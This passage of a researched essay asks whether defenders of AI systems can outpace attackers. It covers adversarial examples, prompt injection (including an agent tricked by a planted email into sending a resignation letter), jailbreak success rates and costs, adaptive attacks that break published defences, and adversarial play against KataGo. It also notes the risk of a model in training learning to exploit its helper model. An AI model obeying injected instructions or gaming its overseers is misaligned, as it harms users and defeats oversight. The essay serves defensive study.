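# Will defenders gain an edge over attackers once transformative AI raises the stakes of adversarial robustness?

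## What does it mean to say defenders could gain an edge?

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. It concerns the worst input an attacker can find, and a system that is very accurate on average over the inputs it ordinarily meets can still do very badly on that one. Researchers have worked on the problem since about 2013, at first with programs that label pictures and later with game-playing systems and the language models behind chatbots. Attackers have mostly had the advantage. In 2023 two researchers suggested that this might change with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

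### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model make a mistake. The standard example involves an image classifier, which is a program that sorts pictures into categories. The classifier labels a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change to the pixels too faint for a person to see, it labels the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence (figures from the overview *Adversarial Examples*, 2018).

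The picture comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which also explains why such a faint change can have such a large effect. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each of its n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every input moves by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each move then raises the sum, and if the weights have average size m, the total increase is ε × m × n. No input changes by more than ε, but the increase grows with the number of inputs, and a picture has a great many. With 150,000 inputs, weights averaging 0.01 in size and moves of 0.007 (numbers chosen only for illustration), the sum rises by 10.5.

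Deep neural networks are not linear in this way, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the trick to work on them too. Their recipe for the change η is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the direction that makes the error larger, and the attacker moves every pixel by ε in that direction. This is cheap, since the calculation is one that developers already run constantly in order to train the network.

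An input counts as adversarial if the attacker meant it to cause a mistake, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the manipulation need not be invisible. Attacks on language models are often written in plain words. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI described one against the agent in its Atlas browser, an AI system that reads pages, clicks and types on a user's behalf. An automated attacker, which OpenAI had trained to look for weaknesses, planted an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email, took the instructions as genuine and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

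This kind of attack is called a prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input that makes the model give help its developer trained it to refuse.

### Measuring attacks, and training against them

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack achieves its aim. This rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, reports that a single prompt-injection attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. An attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's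 Claude Opus 5.

It also matters which attacks the testers try. An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence, and defences that look strong against old attacks often fail against adaptive ones. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking published defences, describes an image classifier from a paper at a top security conference. The classifier became more accurate when an attacker followed the gradient in the direction that should have increased its error. Carlini reversed the direction by changing one character of code, and accuracy fell to 5%, compared with about 92% on clean images. Language models show much the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 recent defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although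 the originally reported rates were near zero for the majority.

The oldest general remedy is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks found against it so that it learns to resist them. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with a network that reads handwritten digits. They continually generated new adversarial examples against the current version of the network and gave them the same weight as ordinary digits in the training objective. This cut the network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly reduced its error on ordinary digits. But the test used the same attack method as the training, so a more inventive attacker could have fooled the network at least 17.9% of the time. When the network did misread an adversarial example, its confidence in the wrong answer still averaged 81.4%.

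OpenAI now does something similar on a far larger scale by continuously training its browser agent against its automated attacker. Making a model more robust in this way often worsens its ordinary performance or costs money, a tradeoff known as the robustness tax.

### The offence-defence balance

Success rates alone don't show who is winning, because they leave out what each side spent. Security scholars compare the two sides using the idea of an offence-defence balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, informally describe it as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. Scholars commonly measure it as a ratio of costs. In an example the paper quotes from an earlier scholar, a state that must invest $3 million to defeat a neighbour that has invested $1 million faces a balance of 3:1.

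Garfinkel and Dafoe object that a single ratio assumes too much. It implies that $6 million would just suffice against $2 million, and so on up, and nothing guarantees that. Their own measure lets the ratio vary with the size of the defence:

R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

Here D is what the defender invests, A is what the attacker invests, F(A, D) is the success the attacker can expect from those investments, and S* is the level of success in question. The denominator is the smallest investment with which the attacker can expect to reach S*. In the example R is 1/3, and a larger value means an easier attack. Since R depends on D, today's balance may be a poor guide to the balance after both sides have multiplied their budgets, which is the situation the 2023 argument is about.

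The balance between offence and defence is also specific to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that scholars lean towards thinking offence has the advantage in cyber conflict but have not reached a consensus, even though frequent breaches might seem to settle the question.

### The argument of 2023

In March 2023, Adam Gleave and Euan McLean of FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, published *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Most of the essay is about helper models, which developers use to train, judge or check other AI systems, and the danger that the system being trained will learn to exploit its helper. The argument about defenders takes up only a few paragraphs.

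Gleave and McLean's best guess was that a moderately resourced adversary could exploit every machine learning system then doing a non-trivial task, and they saw limited progress in almost a decade of research. They also thought the robustness tax was substantial. A leading certified method of 2022, which came with a mathematical guarantee against input changes within a stated limit, classified 84% of ordinary images correctly, a level that models without such protection had reached four years earlier. But they argued that a decade of work by one academic community is small compared with what transformative AI would bring to the problem. Their argument has four premises.

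1. Higher stakes raise spending. In 2023 few people were losing large sums to AI vulnerabilities. Once a large fraction of world output depends on vulnerable AI systems, robustness could easily attract resources comparable to all spending on information security, or even to a nation's defence budget. Either would be orders of magnitude more than the field received in 2023.
2. Automated R&D lowers the cost of research. If AI systems do work that human researchers used to do, the same money buys more research on robustness, and possibly better research.
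3. Attackers gain from both. Widely deployed AI systems are more lucrative targets, and attackers can automate their research as well.
4. Defenders still win if robustness has technical solutions that are hard to find but, once someone has found them, extremely difficult or impossible to break.

The argument depends mostly on the last of these, a lasting solution. More money and cheaper research are reasons to expect faster progress, but attackers get both too. Gleave and McLean call a fixed balance between attack and defence "a natural outside view", since improvements in machine learning tend to help both. A lasting solution would favour defenders because they would have to find it only once, and further spending by attackers would then achieve nothing. The essay's precedent is encryption, where code-makers eventually pulled ahead of code-breakers.

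Gleave and McLean do not claim that such a solution exists for AI systems. They say only that "it is possible" that transformative AI will bring a shift in favour of defenders, which is not a forecast that it will.

The spending premise also has a gap, because higher stakes give people a reason to reduce their losses but not necessarily to buy robustness. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), a survey, found that many threats did not justify the cost of robust models, sometimes because an attack was unlikely and sometimes because a better safeguard existed outside the model. Attacks become more likely as AI systems become more valuable targets, but the outside safeguards may still be better, so some of the new money could go to them.

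### What counts as solved, and how likely it seemed

Gleave and McLean set a deliberately low bar. They count adversarial robustness as solved if nobody can, in practice, exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. They would tolerate bounded losses, such as attackers always being able to trick AI systems into handing over 10% more resources in a trade. They would even accept attackers temporarily diverting most of an AI system's resources, as long as this causes no permanent harm and the attackers eventually run out of such tricks.

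So other statements about "solving" the problem may not be directly comparable with the essay's. When OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", it compared the attacks to scams and social engineering on the web. Prompt injection could persist as those have, and robustness would still count as solved in Gleave and McLean's sense so long as no attack led to a catastrophe. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, by Anthropic's own account, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser test scenarios. This is a striking result for one kind of attack, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. The test also does not address whether an attacker could cause a catastrophe.

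Given this low bar, Gleave and McLean gave subjective probabilities of 20% that robustness is solved before transformative AI, 45% that it is solved afterwards, and 35% that it is never solved. They thought an early solution could come from an algorithmic breakthrough or from gradual gains as systems become more capable. As a reason it might never be solved, they noted that people's intelligence does not stop others from manipulating them, sometimes to an extreme degree.

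On these numbers, if transformative AI arrives with the problem still open, the chance of a later solution is 45/80, or about 56%. That covers every route to a solution, including the possibility that more general systems are less easily fooled, so the probability that the mechanism in the four premises produces the solution must be lower. The figures are two informed people's judgements from early 2023, not based on a model or data set, and they predate all the language-model results above.

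### Three meanings of "edge"

Someone who expects defenders to gain an edge may have any of three things in mind.

The weakest sense of an edge is that attacks cost more than they yield, so a rational attacker has no financial reason to attack. OpenAI's stated aim to "raise the cost of exploitation" suggests this sense. It leaves out the defender's spending, so a bank would have an edge even if it spent $10 million a year to ensure that an attack costing $50,000 brought in only $20,000.

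A second meaning is that defence costs less than attack. Even then, an attack can still be worthwhile. In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Rebecca Slayton examined Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment equipment. She concluded that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it set the nuclear programme back by less than three months. Yet the perceived benefits greatly exceeded the costs for both sides.

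The most demanding meaning is that catastrophic attacks become infeasible for anyone with a realistic budget, which is what Gleave and McLean mean by "solved". Nasr and colleagues distinguish defences that are as hard to break as cryptography from those that take a few days of GPU computing to break. The second kind makes an attack more expensive, but a determined state or criminal group can still afford it.

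The premise that spending on defence will rise mainly supports the claim that attacks will stop being profitable, though only partly, because the higher stakes that draw money into defence also increase what attackers can gain. Higher spending does not show that defence will be cheaper than attack, since on its own it makes defence more expensive. Cheaper research could lower the cost of defence relative to attack, but only if automation cuts defenders' costs by more than attackers'. The premise about attackers' gains supports no version of the edge. It counts against the claim that attacks will stop being profitable, because successful attacks will yield more, and against the claim that defence will be cheaper, because attacks will get cheaper too.

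Only the premise about lasting solutions leads to infeasibility. If it holds, defenders also have an edge against catastrophic attacks in the other two senses, because an attack that cannot succeed yields nothing and no budget is large enough to mount it. The premise doesn't settle whether they have an edge in either sense against smaller attacks. Robustness could count as solved while an attacker still made large profits by skimming 10% from trades across an economy run by AI systems. The 35% for "never solved" also includes worlds in which catastrophic attacks remain possible but are so expensive that hardly anyone tries them.

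Which meaning of "edge" to use also depends on who the attacker is. Thieves and governments can weigh costs against gains, so a defender can hope to deter them by making attacks too expensive. But when a system in training learns to fool its helper model, its search for an exploit is part of the training run, which the developer is already paying for. Raising the cost of attacks does little to deter this kind of attacker, which worried Gleave and McLean more than thieves did.

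## How hard is it to exploit AI systems now?

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and McLean thought that attackers could exploit every serious machine learning system of 2023. They conceded that much the same is true of ordinary software, but found that machine learning systems were often "alarmingly easy" to exploit. Most major operating systems almost certainly have flaws that would let an outsider take control of a computer remotely, but most attackers can't find one.

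There is good evidence that determined attackers can still break nearly any AI system they target. There is less evidence on how much effort this takes, but it now seems to vary enormously between systems.

### A superhuman program that loses to a weak player

Some of the best evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and the size of this search is measured in "visits". At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

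The team chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. In Go the opponent is always trying to make you lose, so a program that plays well on average should also do well against the worst opponent. Self-play should expose any easily found weakness, and training should then remove it. In an idealised form, self-play provably arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Search gives the program a chance to catch its own mistakes, and the attacker can only make legal moves. Go also has no built-in tradeoff between performance and robustness, since playing well means resisting a hostile opponent.

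The researchers trained a second Go-playing network, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but could not see its parameters. The first adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then gave KataGo a simple hard-coded rule against this attack, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a rematch. They responded by training a new adversary against the patched program, using less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. When KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, the new adversary won 97% of games against the original version and 96% against the patched one. It also won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

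Most amateurs can beat this adversary at Go. It wins against KataGo by leading it into blunders that a person would avoid, and KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Finding the weakness took thousands of days of processor time, but exploiting it afterwards took almost none.

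The result is strong evidence against the idea that capable systems become robust automatically. It also gives a first hint of how much computing attacks require. The second adversary needed roughly a hundred times as much as the first, although some of the extra went into beating KataGo when it used search, which the first adversary could barely do.

### Trying to harden KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began a mild form of adversarial training, in which 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the latest version, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for about 50% longer, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slight variation on its old strategy.

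Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more serious defences would hold. They started with the KataGo developers' own approach, which had by then been running for much longer. New adversaries still beat the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, and one of them, trained with 6% as much computing as KataGo, used a quite different strategy. After the developers added positions from these attacks to the training data, the researchers trained another adversary, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

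The team also ran a nine-round arms race, in each round training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and then training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo soon won over 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on, given a moderate amount of search. But the final version still lost 42% of games at 65,536 visits to the last adversary, which had used 26% as much computing. A separately trained adversary used under 5% as much and won 81% of games at 512 visits, though it did worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

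Finally, they replaced the program's neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. The same family of attacks also beat the new version. The team now suspects that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

Most of the successful attacks on KataGo were variations on one theme. People can hardly tell the variations apart and find them all equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn them more or less one by one. This is a problem for defenders who hope to make a system safe by patching it, because each patch stops only a narrow set of attacks and the attacker only has to find another that works.

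The experiments do suggest that hardening made attacks more difficult. Retraining the adversary against the hardened network took more compute per point of win rate than training it against the original had, and Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make KataGo computationally infeasible to exploit. Tseng and colleagues found that the KataGo from their nine-round contest was harder to beat at high search settings than the original. But neither team came close to making KataGo infeasible to exploit, and the attackers always used well under half the compute that had gone into the program they were attacking.

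That proportion is a little unfair to the defenders, since most of KataGo's computing power went into playing Go well rather than resisting attack. The proportion is more troubling for the helper models that Gleave and McLean worried about. A system that learns to exploit its helper during training can, like the Go adversary, try things and see how the helper responds, and it may well have more computing power than the helper.

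### Published defences for language models

Language models lack the features that made Go look promising for defenders. They accept almost any text, and they have to be useful to cooperative users as well as robust to hostile ones.

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 recent defences, which covered most of the approaches then in use. Defences that add protective instructions to the model's prompt had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of prompt injections, but adaptive attacks raised the success rate to over 95%. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Four of the defences were products and research systems that use a separate filter to detect attacks, and success rates were above 90% against three of them and 71% against the fourth. Another defence relied on the attacker not knowing a hidden detail of the set-up. It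 let through 76% of attacks from an attacker who knew nothing about the defence and 95% from one who knew how it worked.

The team also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants. In the scenarios where they compared people with an automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded every time. In earlier research on image classifiers, by contrast, algorithms that were cheap to run were far better than any human at finding attacks. So at least in late 2025, a good attack on a well-defended language model still tended to need skilled human labour, which is expensive. Automation could remove much of that expense.

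These results don't quite show that defending language models is hopeless, though they are sometimes read that way. The researchers explain that they gave themselves generous computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. In the filter tests, the attacker could also see the filter's confidence scores, which an outsider often can't. They tested most defences one at a time, whereas a large developer usually combines several. However, they report that combining filters did not stop their attacks either.

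### Guards against an attacker who adapts

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much difference adaptation makes. It tested two automated jailbreak tools that revise their prompts after seeing how the target responds. The main target was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it. The model was protected by either Llama Guard 3, a filter model from Meta, or SafeHarbor, which looks up relevant safety rules before the model acts.

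The guards helped a good deal against fixed requests. Llama Guard 3 cut the success rate from 26% to 3% for plain harmful requests and from 26% to 8% for a stored set of adversarial prompts. The table shows that the guards helped much less against the adaptive tools. It also includes two other open-weight models and the new defence the paper proposes.

| Model | Attack tool | No guard | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor | Self-Evolving Defense |
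|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 97.9% | 93.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 39.9% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 14.9% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 15.6% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

According to the paper, a guard that nearly eliminates a fixed attack still fails in roughly one episode in three once the X-Teaming attacker adapts. DeepSeek's guards did even worse against the other attack tool, which got through more than nine times in ten. Neither figure should be applied to AI systems in general, because the choice of model mattered more than the choice of guard. With no guard, Kimi K3 resisted AutoDAN-Turbo far better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash did with any of the older guards.

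The guards also reduced the share of harmless multi-step tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed on a benchmark, from 67% to 42% with SafeHarbor and to 58% with Llama Guard 3.

The new defence keeps learning while in use. After each episode, another call to the same model judges whether the attack worked, and if it did, the system writes a general rule to apply next time. This greatly reduced attack success and left performance on the same harmless tasks at 63%. But the defence's designers also ran the test, which used the same attack tools repeatedly and limited the number of queries for each request. The tools adapted their prompts, but nobody had designed a new attack specifically for this defence. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked at least this good before someone designed an attack for them.

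### The best and worst defended commercial models

Developers who run a model on their own servers can combine several safeguards. They can screen its inputs and outputs, and monitor its reasoning and internal signals before it answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) measured how well such safeguards worked in July 2026, using the flagship models of four companies. The team is from FAR.AI and includes Gleave, who also co-wrote both Go papers, so much of the evidence in this area comes from a small group of people.

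The researchers collected 67 known jailbreak techniques. A computer picked 1,000 combinations of them at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. The researchers tried these combinations on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these areas.

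| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, which also gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 if the attacker only wants help with cyber attacks. The dollar amounts assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as market prices. They also don't account for the advantage of experience. More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, so someone that skilled would hardly need to search.

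For the two strongest models, $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. Zero successes in 1,000 random attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.3%, so the cost might be near the bound or far higher. The automated graders also missed about 24% of the successful responses that human reviewers identified, so the success counts for all four models may be too low.

A more serious limitation is that Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search for a weakness by repeatedly querying the live target. They did so because of the expense, and they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The best-defended systems therefore got their perfect scores without facing these attacks, and the report calls their safeguards "still imperfect". A good jailbreak score is also weak evidence of resistance to other attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two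 models with a perfect score, did far worse than Claude Opus 5 in the prompt-injection figures published on Schneier on Security.

This test can't show how quickly the best safeguards are improving, because the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. But FAR.AI's researchers say, based on their own and others' recent testing, that these companies' current safeguards are much more robust than earlier ones. They attribute this to over a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Newer models are not always safer, though. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten biological jailbreaks that the expert's combinations had found in Grok 4.3, but it had a similar or greater number in each of the other four areas, and the random search found more in it overall.

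### Open-weight models

FAR.AI's leaderboard covers only models that companies keep on their own servers. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) separately tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. It refused every harmful request they made directly, but each of their three attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time in every area they tested. The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of a person's time and required no special expertise in machine learning. The quickest was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

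DeepSeek seems to be near the bottom of the range. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are also open-weight models, and both held up much better against adaptive tools in the tests by Le and colleagues. In July, F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security vendor, reported that one downloadable model had reached a level of security previously seen only in closed models, while GLM-5.2 combined near-frontier capability with a security score of about 47. Scores for the latest flagship models ranged from 16 for Grok 4.3, a closed model, to 93 for Claude Sonnet 5. A month later, F5 Labs judged that open models were catching up in capability but not in security. The exact scores deserve some caution because they come from a vendor's index, but their wide spread matches FAR.AI's findings.

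Open-weight models have two security disadvantages that better training doesn't remove. Someone who runs a private copy can leave out any external filters and interfere directly with how the model produces its answers, so tests that use only prompts understate what an attacker can do. The developer also cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on those copies will keep working, while one for a hosted model may soon stop working.

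### Breakable at a price

The best AI systems can have become much harder to break even if every system that somebody seriously attacked has broken. An attacker with enough time and skill can show that a system is breakable by finding a single successful attack, but how hard the system is to break depends on how much searching that takes. Manufacturers of safes likewise don't claim that no one can open them, and they charge more for models that take longer to open.

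For an economic argument the amount of searching matters a great deal. Suppose finding a jailbreak costs c, each use of it brings in g and costs k, and the attacker can use it n times before it stops working. The attack is profitable if

n × (g − k) > c

If each use yields, say, a net $10, a jailbreak that costs $58 to find pays for itself after six uses, and one that costs $14,000 needs more than 1,400. A defender can therefore make attacks unprofitable without making them impossible, either by raising the cost of finding a jailbreak (c) or by noticing attacks quickly to limit the number of uses (n). Developers of hosted models can do both. The recycled DeepSeek jailbreak took about 15 minutes of work, and there is no limit on how many times it can be used.

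This reasoning is weaker when attackers can choose between models. Someone who wants help with a cyber attack will use whichever sufficiently capable model is cheapest to break, so strong safeguards on Claude Fable 5 protect the public only to the extent that less protected models are less capable. As long as a model like Grok 4.5 costs $58 to break, the price of misuse is closer to $58 than to $14,000. In prompt injection, however, the attacker has to break whichever model the victim uses, so most of the benefit of better protection goes to the company that pays for it and to its customers.

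These prices would not matter to a state or a well-funded terrorist group, which could easily spend $14,000 or a hundred times that. Catastrophic attacks are the ones that count in Gleave and McLean's definition of a solution. Current safeguards make such attacks slower and more visible, but nobody has shown that they make them infeasible.

The gap between companies shows that effort improves security. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness the testers found belongs to a known class of attack, and competitors' products already include defences against it. The developers of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore have had better protection in July 2026 without a scientific breakthrough, by spending more on methods that others had already described publicly.

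## Would robustness attract budgets the size of information security or national defence?

Companies that worked hard to secure their models got results, so it matters how much funding the higher stakes of transformative AI would attract. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and McLean compared the likely budget with all spending on information security and with a nation's defence budget. These are quite different comparisons, and they gave no dollar figures for either.

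### What people spend now

Gartner (2026), which sells technology market forecasts, estimates that organisations will spend $2.8 billion in 2026 to secure the AI systems they use. That is up 83% on the year before, which implies about $1.55 billion for 2025. Gartner's latest totals for all information security spending are $217.7 billion in 2025 and $247.5 billion in 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $247.5B security forecast makes post-quantum firewall refreshes the only upgrade* (2026).

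The military figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), which puts world military spending at $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5% of world GDP. The shares in the table are based on the world GDP this implies, about $115 trillion.

| Budget in 2025 | Billions of dollars | Multiple of spending on securing AI | Share of world GDP | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
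| Securing AI | about 1.55 | 1 | 0.001% | Software and platforms that organisations buy to use AI safely |
| Information security, world | 217.7 | 140 | 0.19% | Security software, services and network equipment, including the row above |
| Military, India | 92.1 | 59 | 0.08% | Armed forces, defence ministries, pensions, weapons, military research and aid, but not civil defence or veterans' benefits |
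| Military, Germany | 114 | 74 | 0.10% | As for India |
| Military, Russia (estimate) | 190 | 120 | 0.16% | As for India |
| Military, China (estimate) | 336 | 220 | 0.29% | As for India |
| Military, United States | 954 | 620 | 0.83% | As for India |
| Military, world | 2,887 | 1,900 | 2.5% | As for India |

Only the United States and China spend more on their armed forces than the world spends on information security. A robustness budget that matched Germany's defence spending would be half the size of the world's information security budget, while one that matched US defence spending would be more than four times the size. Gleave and McLean present defence as the larger of their two comparisons, so they presumably had a country like the United States in mind.

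Spending on robustness research is harder to estimate, because the money comes from university grants, public programmes and companies' own laboratories, and much of it also pays for other work. Gleave and McLean say only that the budgets they imagine would be "orders of magnitude" larger than what the field received. Information security budgets are that much larger if robustness research received less than about $2 billion a year, which it very probably did. Even 2,000 full-time researchers at $500,000 each, a deliberately generous guess for 2023, would have cost $1 billion.

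Gartner's $2.8 billion isn't a research budget either. It includes $508 million for AI application security, $433 million for controlling how staff use AI, $275 million for governance platforms and $251 million for AI traffic gateways. Gartner labels the remaining $1,368 million, nearly half the total, "other". Judging by the names, application security is closest to adversarial robustness, and much of the rest pays for deciding who may use which AI tools. The figure also seems to exclude what developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI spend on protecting their own models.

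Gartner expects organisations to spend $48.5 billion in 2026 on "AI-amplified security", which means existing security products with AI built in. These products use AI to defend ordinary computers and networks, so buying them does little to make AI systems themselves harder to fool.

Spending on securing AI is growing quickly, as the premise predicts. Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner expects it to reach $16.4 billion in 2030, nearly six times the 2026 figure. Over the same period, Gartner expects all AI spending to rise from $2.67 trillion to $5.95 trillion and information security spending to rise by about half. Security's share of AI spending would therefore grow but remain under 0.3%, though the true share is somewhat higher because the AI total counts some hardware twice. If spending on securing AI continued to grow after 2030 at about 46% a year, its average rate over the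 previous two years, it would match the 2025 information security budget in around 2037. Transformative AI could bring that date forward, but the present trend is far from producing the budgets that Gleave and McLean describe.

### The losses that would justify such budgets

How much it makes sense to spend depends on the losses the spending would prevent. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out the best-known model of this choice.

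A firm wants to protect something, such as a customer list. Someone attacks it with probability t, and a successful attack costs the firm λ dollars. Gordon and Loeb write L for t × λ, the loss weighted by the chance of an attack. The vulnerability v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security, so the firm's expected loss is vL. Spending z more dollars lowers this probability from v to S(z, v). Gordon and Loeb assume each extra dollar lowers it further, but by less than the dollar before.

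The expected net benefit of spending z is

(v − S(z, v)) · L − z

and the best level of spending, z*, satisfies

−∂S(z*, v)/∂z · L = 1

In words, the firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

To get any further, one has to say something about the shape of S. Gordon and Loeb considered two families of functions:

S₁(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

S₂(z, v) = v^(αz + 1)

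Here α and β describe how effective the spending is. In both families, optimal spending never exceeds vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss.

The reason is easiest to see in the second family. For a given v, S₂ is the same as v · e^(−kz), where k = −α ln v, so every extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. The condition above then gives z* = ln(kvL)/k, or, as a share of the expected loss,

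z*/(vL) = ln(x)/x, where x = kvL

The best level of spending, as a share of the expected loss, is highest at x = e, where it equals 1/e, or about 37%. The share is lower when spending is less effective, because more of it isn't worth the money, and also when spending is more effective, because the firm needs less of it. Most cases fall well short of the maximum, and in the first family with β = 1 the share never exceeds 25%.

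If a firm should never spend more than vL/e, then a budget of z makes sense only when the expected loss, vL, is at least e × z, or about 2.7 times the budget. The table applies this rule to the whole world, treating each budget as a yearly cost.

| Yearly budget for robustness | Billions of dollars | Smallest yearly loss that would justify it, in billions | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing AI, 2026 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 0.007% |
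| Information security | 217.7 | 592 | 0.5% |
| Chinese military | 336 | 913 | 0.8% |
| United States military | 954 | 2,590 | 2.2% |
| World military | 2,887 | 7,850 | 6.8% |

These are the losses people would expect without the spending, so actual losses would be lower if it worked. For instance, where the 37% maximum applies in the second family, spending that much removes about 63% of the risk.

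The threat needed to justify a budget the size of information security's looks modest. If AI systems were responsible for half of world output, attackers would only have to threaten 1% of that half. They would have to threaten about 4.5% to justify a budget the size of America's defence budget, and about 14% to justify one the size of the whole world's military spending. Even the losses that Gleave and McLean were prepared to tolerate could justify the American figure, since attackers who skimmed 10% from half of world output would cost victims 5% of GDP, more than enough to meet that threshold.

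The shares are based on today's economy. If transformative AI doubled world GDP, the same dollar budgets would need only half the percentage losses.

### Where the 37% rule fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether 1/e is a ceiling for every S that meets their assumptions. It isn't. Kjell Hausken published the first counterexamples, but he dropped several of the assumptions to get them. Jan Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, kept to the assumptions and found cases in which the best level of spending comes close to 50% of the expected loss. He started from the function

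S(z, v) = v(1 − z/b)^k for z below b, and 0 for any larger z

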